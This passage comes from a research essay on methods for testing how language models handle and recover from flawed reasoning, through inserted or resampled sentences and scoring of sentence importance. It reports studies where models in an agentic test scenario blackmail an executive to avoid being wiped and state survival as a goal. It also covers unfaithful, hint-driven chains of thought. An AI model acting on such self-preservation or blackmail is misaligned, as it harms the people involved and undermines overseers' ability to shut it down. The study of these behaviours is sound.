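In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey used a cruder insertion to study what such reports depend on. Claude models read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey forced the answer to be a random word, then asked the models whether they had meant to say it. They typically said it was an accident.

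Lindsey then added an internal representation of the forced word to the model's activations while the model was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional more often, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Adding the representation after the forced word did not have a similar effect. This fits the finding by G. and Lindsey that a model can compare its text with a topic it stored earlier. A seed on a subject already represented in the model's activations may therefore be harder to recognise than a random word.

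### Newer models

Current models are probably better at recognising foreign style than Opus 4.5 was. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no writing samples for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts by models from eight other companies, accuracy was at most 35%.

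Models have also become much better at telling human prose from AI prose. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. This could make handwritten seeds easier for models to recognise, since they are human sentences inserted into AI-written text.

However, Desai and colleagues tested whole documents, and a seed may be only one sentence long. A model can also name the right company without being able to distinguish its own writing from that of a closely related model. Their results make it risky to assume that an older model's detection rate still applies, but they don't give a new rate for seeds.

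A model that is better at detecting inserted text is not necessarily better at resisting it. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. This measure concerns whether prefills change the model's behaviour, so it is closer to resistance than to detection. The same card reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. Experimenters therefore need to measure detection and resistance separately for each new model.

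## Drawing seeds from the model's own reasoning

The most direct way to learn how a model handles its own bad reasoning is to collect some of that reasoning and have the model continue from it. An experimenter can sample many possible next sentences at one point in the model's reasoning and keep the flawed ones. If flawed sentences are too rare, the experimenter can use a hint in the prompt to push the model into biased reasoning, then move that reasoning to a prompt without the hint.

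### Sampling sentences and keeping the flawed ones

Macar and colleagues made on-policy seeds by sampling a batch of possible next sentences and keeping those with the meaning they wanted. For the nurse's question, the procedure would be:

1. Fix the context, which is the prompt plus any reasoning the model has already written.
2. Sample the next sentence many times, with the same settings as in the rest of the experiment.
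3. Apply a rule written in advance, such as "gives a reason for leaving the dose out of the record".
4. Keep every sentence that passes, including repeats.
5. Sample 100 continuations from each kept sentence and count how many end in "record it".
6. Sample continuations from the fixed point without selecting anything, to get the baseline.

Repeated seeds should be kept because the goal is to measure an average over the model's flawed starts, weighted by how often each occurs. If the model writes "She could lose her job over one slip" six times, that sentence should count six times. The seeds then need no reweighting, but they represent only the chosen context. To study the model's bad reasoning more generally, the experimenter has to repeat the procedure from many points in many of the model's reasoning chains.

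Macar and colleagues filtered their sentences with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and kept those with embeddings close to that of the intended meaning. This is a reasonable way to find expressions of doubt, but it's riskier for flawed arguments. "Leaving it out is the kinder choice" and "leaving it out is not the kinder choice" share nearly all their words and could easily have similar embeddings. A judge model given a written definition is probably safer.

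Even a good judge makes mistakes, and these errors matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose 2% of 2,500 sampled sentences are flawed, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. The seeds would then be 50 flawed sentences and about 25 sound ones. A third of them would contain nothing to recover from, which would raise the measured recovery rate. With only about 75 seeds, the experimenter can read them all to check for these errors.

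### What the sampling costs

The average number of samples needed is the number of seeds wanted divided by the share of samples that are flawed:

50 seeds ÷ 0.02 = 2,500 samples

Because of chance variation, the experimenter needs about 3,100 samples for a 95% chance of getting at least 50 seeds.

Finding seeds by sampling takes fewer tokens than it might seem, because each sample can stop at the end of one sentence. If 2% of sentences are flawed, finding 50 seeds takes about 2,500 samples, or 75,000 tokens at 30 tokens each. Sampling 100 continuations of 1,000 tokens from each seed then takes 5 million. Finding the seeds takes more tokens than continuing them only when flawed sentences are far rarer. At a rate of 0.02%, the experimenter would need 250,000 samples, or 7.5 million tokens, and would have to classify all of them.

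The experimenter could also skip the insertion, sample 2,500 complete chains, pick out the 50 or so that start badly and count how many end soundly. This estimates the same average, and it works with a closed model that shows its chain of thought but doesn't accept prefills. But it gives only one ending per flawed start. For the three invented flawed starts used earlier, whose average recovery rate was 48%, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 100 continuations from each of 50 seeds.

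### Comparing resampled sentences with inserted ones

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy sentences in two scenarios where a model may expose private information, one about blackmail and one about whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

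The inserted sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, came from four sources: the researchers, another model's reasoning, the tested model's reasoning in a different run, and resampling at the point of insertion. The first three sources are off-policy.

The off-policy sentences barely changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, with reductions of up to 100% for some targets, though the typical effect was smaller. The researchers first chose the five most influential positions in each chain, but random positions gave a similar pattern.

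A judge model also labelled the tested model's immediate response to each insertion as carrying on as before, acknowledging the inserted sentence but keeping its plan, or changing its plan.

| Source of the sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
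| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

These differences are much smaller than the differences in final outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences led to a change of plan almost as often as resampled ones did, but they barely changed how often the model ended up choosing blackmail.

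One reason may be that the label doesn't record the direction of the change. In one published example, the model has just noted that only Kyle can start the wipe. The handwritten sentence expresses doubt about this approach, and the model then considers reporting Kyle's behaviour so that someone removes him. The judge counted this as a change of plan, but the model had moved closer to using the affair. A plan can also change for a sentence or two and then change back, and the judge's extract was too short to show this.

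In a recovery experiment, the text just after a seed is a poor substitute for the final answer, because a continuation that immediately departs from the seed's reasoning may return to it later.

### Why the off-policy sentences had so little effect

In slides about the work, Macar and colleagues suggested that models ignore or overwrite off-policy text because they treat it as "not me" or "not relevant". The results favour the second explanation. If authorship mattered, the model's own sentences from other runs should have had a clear effect, but they had little effect on the final outcome. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored them slightly more often than sentences from another model. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in their rephrasing experiment that foreign phrasing hardly changed resistance.

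Sentences that an AI agent chose with the help of token probabilities also had weaker effects than resampled ones, so low probability alone doesn't explain the gap either. The agent may have picked bland sentences that change very little.

That leaves how well a sentence fits its context and how specific it is. In one example, the model had speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode and could interfere with the wipe. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", a direct objection to that idea. In another, the model had correctly reported from an email that only Kyle could start the wipe. The handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", although there was nothing to be unsure about. The model quoted an email confirming the fact and moved on.

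The judge labelled that second case "no effect", although looking up the email is a sensible response to the doubt. So when the model appears to ignore an inserted doubt, it may sometimes be resolving a misplaced objection.

The resampled sentences had both fit and specific content, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. An experimenter could separate them by writing sentences that respond to exactly what the model has just written, such as "But nobody said she has the passcode." If these worked as well as resampled sentences, experimenters could use handwritten seeds as long as they read the preceding reasoning closely. If they didn't, some other property of the model's own sentences would have to explain the difference.

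In mathematics, handwritten sentences had no effect 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones, which fits this account fairly well. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. A prompt to check the last calculation makes sense after almost any calculation, whereas a general expression of doubt makes sense at only a few points in a plan.

However, the local measurements in mathematics are hard to interpret. The judge also scored the size of each effect from 0 to 5, and resampled sentences had the highest average, 3.84, even though they were labelled "no effect" more often than the other kinds. Unless the average excluded the sentences with that label, they must have averaged at least about 1.4, even if every other resampled sentence scored 5. The scores and labels can't be measuring quite the same thing, so we can't safely conclude from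 either that handwritten sentences work better in mathematics.

Macar and colleagues did not test whether the result also holds for sentences that introduce bad reasoning rather than improve it. If it does, flawed sentences sampled from the model should change its answer more than handwritten ones, and the model should recover less often.

### The same errors in different proportions

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, provide more direct evidence about errors. They trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to notice and correct mistakes that a program had inserted into worked solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. They then cut solutions off just after the first error and let the trained models continue. Some of these errors came from the program, and others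 were natural errors made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

In multiplication, the trained Gemma model recognised 83% of the program's errors but only 20% of the natural ones. The trained Qwen model did better at recognition, but it corrected 99% of the program's errors and only 40% of the natural ones.

The program's errors were worded like the models' own. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors for the same step. Between 95.3% and 99.0% of the natural errors, depending on the model, appeared word for word in the program's output.

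The bias formula given earlier covers this situation, where two sets of seeds contain the same texts in different proportions. The program placed its errors at random steps, most of which the model could probably do correctly. Natural errors occur at steps that are hard for the model. At those steps, the wrong result may still be the model's most likely output, and the models often wrote that they had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

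Training exaggerates the gap, because it included the program's errors but not natural ones. The natural errors also came from closely related models, so they were only approximately on-policy. Still, the experiment shows that realistic wording doesn't make a set of seeds representative. For example, an experimenter who inserts "3 + 4 = 6" into an easy sum is putting the error in a step the model can already do correctly.

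### When off-policy text does have an effect

Off-policy text can sometimes have a substantial effect. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that inserted expressions of uncertainty measurably steered four open models away from mistaken lines of reasoning. Longer passages can also have a large effect, perhaps because they bring their own context. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers combined the prompt for one decision with reasoning the model had written for another. The model gave a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the action the borrowed reasoning had led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had chosen for the actual prompt. But the model had to choose its action immediately, so it had no chance to notice the mismatch and recover.

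A later comparison, *Steering models by editing their chain of thought*, found that off-policy insertions generally redirected models' behaviour better than resampling did. In that study, the researchers resampled to remove particular phrases and accepted whatever the model wrote instead, whereas Macar and colleagues resampled to add a sentence with a chosen meaning. This difference could explain the apparent contradiction between the two results, because a model already heading towards an action can express the same intention in other words, so removing one phrase may change very little. The later result is a good reason to doubt that resampling always has the larger effect, but it is weak evidence about seeds selected for their meaning.

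### Moving biased reasoning to a prompt without the hint

On some questions, the model starts badly so rarely that sampling becomes impractical. It may also go wrong gradually, with no single sentence that an experimenter could call the flaw. For these cases, Macar and colleagues' method of transplanting hinted reasoning is more useful. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

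1. Ask each question 100 times as it stands and 100 times with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, where B is wrong.
2. Keep the questions on which the hint makes the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common.
3. For each question, choose a chain of thought that reaches the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.
4. Cut the chain after its first sentence, after its second, and so on to the end.
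5. Place each portion in the model's reasoning after the same question without the hint.
6. Sample 100 continuations from each portion and record the answers.

The third step keeps the transplanted text plausible. Without it, if the nurse's model had written "as the ward manager says", the seed could refer to a ward manager who isn't in the new prompt.

The method needs 3,000 continuations for a 30-sentence chain and 120,000 for 40 such chains. An experimenter can avoid most of these by cutting each chain only at every fifth sentence, because the effect usually builds slowly.

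Macar and colleagues found 40 suitable questions. An earlier account of the experiment, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, illustrates the gradual rise in hinted answers. A model might choose the wrong answer 10% of the time without any transplanted text, and 30% of the time after the first 8 sentences of a 30-sentence hinted chain. The unhinted model doesn't immediately reject the biased reasoning, but most of its continuations still avoid the wrong answer at that point.

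The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, also appeared 30% less often in hinted chains. The reasoning was therefore flawed partly because it lacked checks, and a handwritten flawed sentence can't reproduce that absence.

### Repeating the transplant on other models

A small follow-up, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, placed the same 14-billion-parameter model's chains in the reasoning of two much smaller models, one from the same DeepSeek family and one from the Qwen3 family. The table shows how often each model gave the hinted wrong answer with nothing transplanted and with the whole chain transplanted.

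| Model continuing the reasoning | Nothing transplanted | Whole chain transplanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (original experiment) | 30% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29% | 93% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31% | 77% |

The follow-up also transplanted chains that the 14-billion-parameter model had written without a hint and that ended in the right answer. The small DeepSeek model followed these about as readily, giving the right answer 91% of the time, compared with 33% with no transplanted reasoning. It seems to follow whatever reasoning it is given. An experimenter who used only flawed seeds might conclude that it is especially bad at recovering from mistakes. Transplanting sound reasoning as well is an easy way to check whether a model follows any seed.

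Qwen3 resisted more, but seemingly because the reasoning conflicted with its existing leaning, not because it recognised bad arguments. On 7 of 35 questions, it usually resisted the hinted chain and followed the correct one. On another 6, it did the reverse. Its answers with nothing transplanted mostly explain the difference. In the first group, it had given the hinted answer about 1% of the time and the right answer 49% of the time. In the second, the figures were 34% for the hinted answer and 5% for the right one.

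The figures for whole chains probably overstate the influence of the reasoning, because whole chains often include the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct solutions that ended with a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. A 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. The last part of a transplant curve may therefore show a small model copying the stated answer. Ending the transplant before the chain first states its answer avoids this.

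The follow-up also found repeated questions in the source data. One file of 47 problems contained only 38 different questions, so the original experiment's 40 questions may include duplicates too. Duplicates wouldn't change the overall pattern, but they would make the results slightly less certain than results from 40 different questions.

### Comparing seeds within the same question

Sampling flawed starts from the model removes one bias but introduces another, because the questions that produce many of them tend to be ones on which the model already leans towards the bad answer. In the transplant experiment, the 14-billion-parameter model chose the hinted wrong answer about 30% of the time before any transplant. A recovery rate measured on such questions doesn't apply to questions the model nearly always gets right.

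The same bias can distort a comparison between sampled and handwritten seeds. Suppose an experimenter samples 1,000 sentences on each of two questions and finds 20 flawed sentences on the nurse's question and 300 on a harder one. The experimenter also writes 50 seeds by hand for each question. Suppose the model recovers 80% of the time on the nurse's question and 30% of the time on the harder one, whether the seed is sampled or handwritten.

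| Source of the seeds | Seeds on the nurse's question | Seeds on the harder question | Recovery rate over all seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 50 | 50 | 55% |
| Sampled from the model | 20 | 300 | 33% |

The overall rates differ by 22 points, even though the rates on each question are identical. The experimenter should therefore calculate the difference in rates between sampled and handwritten seeds for each question, then average those differences.

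Moral questions probably need this precaution as much as factual ones. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, along with versions that changed the presentation but kept the same conflict. Verdicts changed most often on dilemmas where a model was already inconsistent between runs, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model. If seeds act like these changes in presentation, they will also have the largest effect on the inconsistent dilemmas, which supply the most natural seeds.

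If the model produces no flawed starts on a question, the experimenter can still insert a handwritten seed, but has no natural flawed starts on that question to compare it with. If none of 2,500 samples is flawed, the true share is probably below about 0.12%. A bad start that rare may matter little in ordinary use, however poorly the model would recover from it.

Selection can also occur within a single chain. A model is more likely to write a sentence expressing doubt where there is already some reason for doubt. If an experimenter inserts resampled doubts only where the filter finds some, but inserts handwritten doubts everywhere, the resampled ones will look more effective because of their positions. The experimenter should test both kinds at the same positions and drop any position that lacks either kind.

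### How filters and hints change the seeds

Filtering sentences by meaning can favor unusually strong wording. If the experimenter in the nurse example keeps the sentences closest to "leaving it out is the right thing to do", blunt statements will pass and hesitant ones such as "an entry might only worry the family" may not. The model may write hesitant sentences far more often than blunt ones and recover from them at a different rate. A looser filter keeps more of the hesitant sentences but also lets in more sentences that aren't flawed. To check for this bias, the experimenter can have a judge rate how strongly each flawed sentence is worded, without knowing which ones the filter kept, and then compare the ratings of the kept and rejected sentences.

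Choosing seeds from chains that ended badly has a similar effect. Such chains are easy to find, but they over-represent the flawed starts from which the model seldom recovers. In the earlier example with three flawed starts, the true average recovery rate was 48%. Sampling new continuations only from the starts of chains that ended in hiding the error lowers the expected rate to 44%. The bias would be larger if the starts differed more in how often the model recovers from them. Macar and colleagues chose their hinted chains this way, which suited their question about how a hint works but would make their results underestimate recovery.

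Transplanted reasoning is also only approximately on-policy, because the model wrote it in response to a different prompt. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint usually changes a word's probability only slightly, for example from 10% to 15%, and rarely makes a very unlikely word likely. This was a hunch that the researchers had not systematically tested. They did find that a simple classifier could use word counts to tell hinted chains from unhinted ones with 65% to 75% accuracy. The sentences that most increased the rate of hinted answers also tended to be the ones the hint had affected most, so the approximation may be worst for the sentences that most influence the answer.

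Small changes in probability also add up. If a hint raises the probability of each of 10 choices from 10% to 15%, the whole passage becomes about 58 (1.5^10) times as likely, a difference of about 4 nats. With 60 such choices, the difference would be about 24 nats.

Unlike a person's writing, hinted reasoning has a probability that the experimenter can calculate. With an open model, the experimenter can score the same passage after the hinted prompt and after the unhinted one. If the experimenter has sampled many hinted chains and selected them by a fixed rule, weighting each chain by the ratio of the two probabilities gives an estimate of recovery from the reasoning the model would produce without the hint. This could work with a few hundred chains at 4 nats, but at 24 nats it would fail for the same reason as with handwritten seeds, so short transplanted passages are safer than long ones.

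## Finding which reasoning steps drive the conclusion

Suppose one of the nurse's unseeded chains ends in leaving the dose out, and an experimenter wants to know which of the model's own sentences led to that answer. This differs from testing recovery because the experimenter inserts nothing. The usual method is to remove a sentence, let the model write something else in its place, and see whether the answers change.

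### Scoring a single sentence

The score is called counterfactual importance. For one sentence in the nurse's chain, the experimenter would:

1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and sample 100 continuations. Each starts with a replacement sentence and runs to an answer.
2. Discard the continuations whose replacement means the same as the original sentence.
3. Count the answers in the rest. This is the answer distribution without the sentence.
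4. Cut the original chain just after the sentence, sample 100 continuations and count their answers. This is the distribution with the sentence.
5. Measure how far apart the two distributions are.

Resampling the sentence has an advantage over deleting it, which would leave a gap the model would not have produced. The model generates the replacement at that exact point, so the replacement is on-policy.

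The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, applied to answers:

importance = Σ P(answer without the sentence) × ln [P(answer without) ÷ P(answer with)]

Suppose the sentence is "The next doctor will rely on this record." With it, the invented answers split 70/30 between "record it" and "leave it out". Without it, they split 40/60:

0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.7) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.3) = −0.224 + 0.416 ≈ 0.19 nats

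The score is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit. Swapping the distributions changes the score slightly, to 0.18, so a report should state the order.

Step 2 can change the result a lot. Suppose 60 of the 100 replacements restate the point about the next doctor and, like the original, lead to "record it" 70% of the time. Without the filter, the rate after resampling would be 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%, and the score would fall from 0.19 to 0.03 nats. The sentence would look unimportant because the model was likely to make the point anyway.

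### From forking tokens to sentences

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues looked for points where choosing a different token could have changed the rest of the text. They took a single answer from GPT-3.5 and, at each token, sampled continuations from each of the likely alternatives. They used a second model to extract the final answers, then weighted these by the probability of each alternative to get an answer distribution for every position in the text.

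They then used a statistical model to find positions where the distribution changed abruptly. In one chain about a film actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, when nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara. They found such changes in many chains across seven tasks, some at punctuation marks or spaces. A separate analysis estimated how likely a chain was to get as far as it did without sampling a token that would have sent it toward a different answer.

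Many of the smaller jumps in curves like these are probably noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,000 continuations at each position with two 8-billion-parameter models, and the curves became smooth almost everywhere except at a few forks. The error fell roughly with the inverse square root of the number of samples, as expected if the jitter came from sampling rather than from the model's sensitivity to each token. An experimenter with 20 samples per position could easily mistake noise for forks.

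Bogdan and colleagues studied sentences instead of tokens, since sentences are fewer and easier to interpret, and introduced counterfactual importance. They used the 14-billion-parameter R1 model on ten mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types, such as recalling a fact, computing, planning and managing uncertainty (including backtracking).

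Among the common sentence types, planning and uncertainty sentences had the highest average importance. Computation sentences, the most common type at about a third of the total, were less important on average, as were recalled facts. The pattern was similar in an 8-billion-parameter R1 model. So the decision to convert a number to decimal, for example, seems to matter more than any single line of the conversion.

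They also measured how sentences affect later sentences, which is more relevant to recovery. In one problem, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. After reaching a difference of 89, the model wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence raised the probability of each of five later checking steps by 25 to 32 percentage points. The reasoning still ended in a wrong answer, so a sentence can make a model check its work without making it recover.

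The ranking of sentence types may not hold for other models. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested small Qwen3 models on problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with 50 continuations at each step. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In correct chains from a 1.7-billion-parameter model in reasoning mode, uncertainty steps were again among the most often consequential, but so were computation steps. In incorrect chains, steps that stated the final answer were most often consequential, although Bogdan and colleagues had found that type the least important. The two studies used different models and scores, so an experimenter shouldn't assume from its type alone that a planning sentence matters.

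Du and colleagues also found that consequential steps are rare. They made up about 2% of the smallest model's steps with reasoning mode off, and even less with it on. When reasoning mode improved that model's accuracy, it was mainly because more chains were likely to succeed from the first step, not because more recovered halfway through.

### When the removed idea comes back

After a sentence is removed, the model can write the same idea later in the chain. Suppose the experimenter removes the fourth sentence of the nurse's chain, "She could lose her job over one slip." The model writes about the ward's routine instead, then mentions her job in sentence nine. The answers may hardly change, but the experimenter hasn't tested what happens without the idea. Counterfactual importance checks only the sentence at the point of removal, so it misses the later mention.

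Macar and colleagues therefore measured how hard it is to get rid of an idea, which they called resilience. Their procedure works like this:

1. Resample the chain from the target sentence onwards.
2. Search the whole new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If it is close enough to count as a match, resample again from that sentence and add one to the score.
4. Stop when no match appears, or after a fixed number of rounds.

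If the idea of losing her job comes back at sentence nine, then at sentence fourteen, and then not at all, its resilience is 2.

The same procedure produces continuations in which the idea never returns. Macar and colleagues used these to compute a stricter score, which they called counterfactual++ importance. It compares the distribution of answers when the sentence is kept with the distribution when a sentence with a different meaning replaces it and no later sentence resembles the original.

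### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied these scores to their blackmail scenario. When a model writes "My primary goal is survival" and then blackmails the executive who is about to wipe it, readers naturally take that sentence as the reason for the blackmail.

For each of four open models, they collected 20 reasoning chains that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the outcomes into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, planning or self-preservation.

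Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter score was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats, equivalent to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points for a model otherwise split evenly between two outcomes. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, scored higher. Ordinary counterfactual scores had differed little between sentence types.

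Macar and colleagues also inserted handwritten and resampled self-preservation statements into chains. Neither kind had much effect on the rate of blackmail. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on the stricter score.

Narrow labelling probably doesn't explain the low score. The judge had instructions to label a plan as self-preservation if it emphasised survival, so the category should have included some of the more influential sentences. Removing the sentence "My primary goal is survival" still leaves the description of the wipe in the scenario, and a plan to make the executive cancel the wipe serves the model's survival even without that sentence.

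So the result is good evidence that *stating* the motive made little difference in these chains, but much weaker evidence about whether the motive was there. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether current models act from self-preservation.

### Problems with the scores

**The cut-off for "a different meaning" is arbitrary.** Bogdan and colleagues compared sentences by their embeddings and counted a replacement as different if its similarity to the original was below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median across their data, so half of all replacements counted as different regardless of how many actually changed the meaning. Macar and colleagues also used the median, with another embedding model. As with choosing seeds, embeddings may miss a "not" that reverses a sentence, in which case the filter would discard the replacements that matter most.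 An experimenter can check a sample of the pairs by hand, or rescore them all with a stricter and a looser cut-off to see whether the ranking changes.

**Keeping only continuations without the idea is a selection.** The stricter score chooses continuations by something that happens after the sentence was removed, and this can create importance where there is none. Suppose the sentence about losing her job has no effect, and the nurse's answers split 50/50 with or without it. A model that is already heading towards leaving the dose out tends to mention her job along the way. Among the continuations after removal:

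| Ending | Continuations | Mention her job later | Never mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Record it | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The stricter score uses only the right-hand column, where 80% end in "record it". Comparing that with 50/50 gives 0.19 nats, the same as in the earlier example, where the sentence did change the answer.

This problem affects the two blackmail findings differently. Statements about survival are probably more common in continuations that end in blackmail, so the selection should have raised their score, but it was still close to zero. The higher score for planning is less secure, because a continuation that never contains a plan to threaten the executive very likely doesn't threaten him, whatever effect the removed sentence had.

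**Sentences that the model nearly always writes are hard to score.** If 95 of 100 replacements mean the same as the original, only five continuations remain for the comparison. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten. Small samples also push it upwards, because any chance difference between two distributions counts as importance. For a question with two answers, the average score of a sentence with no effect is roughly:

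½ × (1 ÷ continuations without the sentence + 1 ÷ continuations with it)

This is 0.01 nats with 100 on each side and 0.055 with 10 and 100. Bogdan and colleagues found fewer replacements with a different meaning for computation sentences than for planning sentences. Noise should therefore have raised the computation scores more, so it is unlikely to explain why planning sentences scored higher.

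The self-preservation scores are well below 0.01, though the filter must have left fewer than 100 continuations for many sentences. Scores this low may come from pooled counts, or from points where almost every continuation ended the same way. Either way, the difference between 0.001 and 0.003 is too small to mean much.

Du and colleagues point out that the divergence score doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards an answer or away from it. The score can also rise because of changes in answers that are irrelevant to the analysis. In a multiple-choice question, a sentence that moves continuations from one wrong option to another gets a high score even if the right answer is no more likely than before.

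Their alternative is the advantage, a measure from reinforcement learning. It is the rate of a chosen answer with the sentence minus the average rate when the model continues freely from the point before it. In the example where 60% of replacements made the same point, the advantage is 70 − 58 = 12 percentage points. The difference from continuations that don't make the point is 70 − 40 = 30. If replacements with the same meaning have the same effect, the two are related:

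advantage = (1 − share of replacements with the same meaning) × difference

The advantage needs no filter and keeps the sign of the effect, but it is close to zero for any sentence the model was almost certain to write. Du and colleagues accept this, giving the example of a model that works out part of a logical expression it would have worked out from any starting point. The step is necessary, but it doesn't change which answer to expect from the model. For a study of recovery, the filtered difference is usually the better choice, because the experimenter wants to know how the bad argument affects the answer, not how predictable the argument was. Reporting that difference in percentage points instead of nats also shows its direction.

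**A token limit can create a false turning point.** If continuations are limited to 1,000 tokens, those that start late in a chain finish more often because they have less work left. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) measured how much of the apparent progress in mathematical reasoning came from this effect. Bulut cut chains from two small open models at many points, sampled four short continuations from each, and looked for the point where most began to succeed. He then let the models restart the problem with the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 problem-model pairs met both of his conditions: continuing from the turning point clearly beat that fresh start, and a fresh start of 4,096 tokens did not reliably solve the problem.

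Neighbouring sentences differ by only a few tokens, so the limit should have little effect on the score of a single sentence. It matters more when an experimenter interprets the whole curve as gradual progress. Letting continuations run to the end, and reporting how many never finish, would mostly solve the problem.

**Resampling measures how a sentence changes later text, not what happens inside the model.** The model may also use information it never writes down, or settle on an answer while reading the question and then write reasons for it. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) tested more directly whether a model with 0.5 billion parameters uses its chain of thought. They replaced its internal activations for the chain of thought with activations from a run that had no reasoning, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.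 On four of eight questions, it fell no further than when they replaced activations elsewhere in the prompt. Eight questions and one very small model are too little to establish how common this is, but the results show that a model sometimes barely uses the chain of thought in its context.

### What it costs, and cheaper methods

Sampling 100 continuations at each sentence of a 60-sentence chain produces 6,000 continuations. The continuations sampled after one sentence also serve as the ones sampled before the next, so each comparison needs only one new set. If sentences average 30 tokens and continuations are on average half as long as the chain, the total is about 5.4 million tokens. Measuring resilience takes more computation, because every round needs new continuations. Macar and colleagues consider the computation required to be the main limitation of the method.

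One way to use fewer continuations is to sample fewer per sentence and smooth the results. The method in *Forking Fast* finds the likely forks and averages neighbouring positions between them. For the reasoning model, 30 continuations per sentence with smoothing were about as accurate as 90 without it, which would reduce the 6,000 continuations to 1,800. At 100 per sentence, smoothing improved accuracy by almost nothing. It was also slightly worse than the raw data at the largest forks, which an experimenter most wants to find. Resampling only every few sentences also uses fewer continuations, but it can miss a fork or misplace it.

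Another way is to sample lightly from each of many chains. Macar and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model that decided whether to interview job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 chains and resampled once at every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences from different chains and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" within each group. Sentences restating that "the question is whether to interview" raised the rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, sentences mentioning that the applicant was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

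The same data show why correlation is an unreliable substitute. Chains that included "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in "no" 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

For a seeded study, sampling a little from many chains works better than sampling heavily from one. With 6,000 continuations, an experimenter can sample 100 per sentence in one 60-sentence chain, or one per sentence in 100 chains of that length. Sampling once per sentence reveals little about any particular sentence, but across 100 chains it provides an estimate of the effect of a kind of argument in the many contexts where the model uses it.

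*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling altogether. The method deletes each sentence in turn and has the model process the rest of the chain without generating anything. If a later sentence becomes much less likely, the deleted one supported it. A 60-sentence chain needs a little over 60 such passes, plus one for each sentence of the question. On school word problems, the resulting scores matched the models' behaviour better than scores from an earlier method by Bogdan and colleagues, which hides sentences from the model. The improvement was as much as 15% to 30%, depending on the model.

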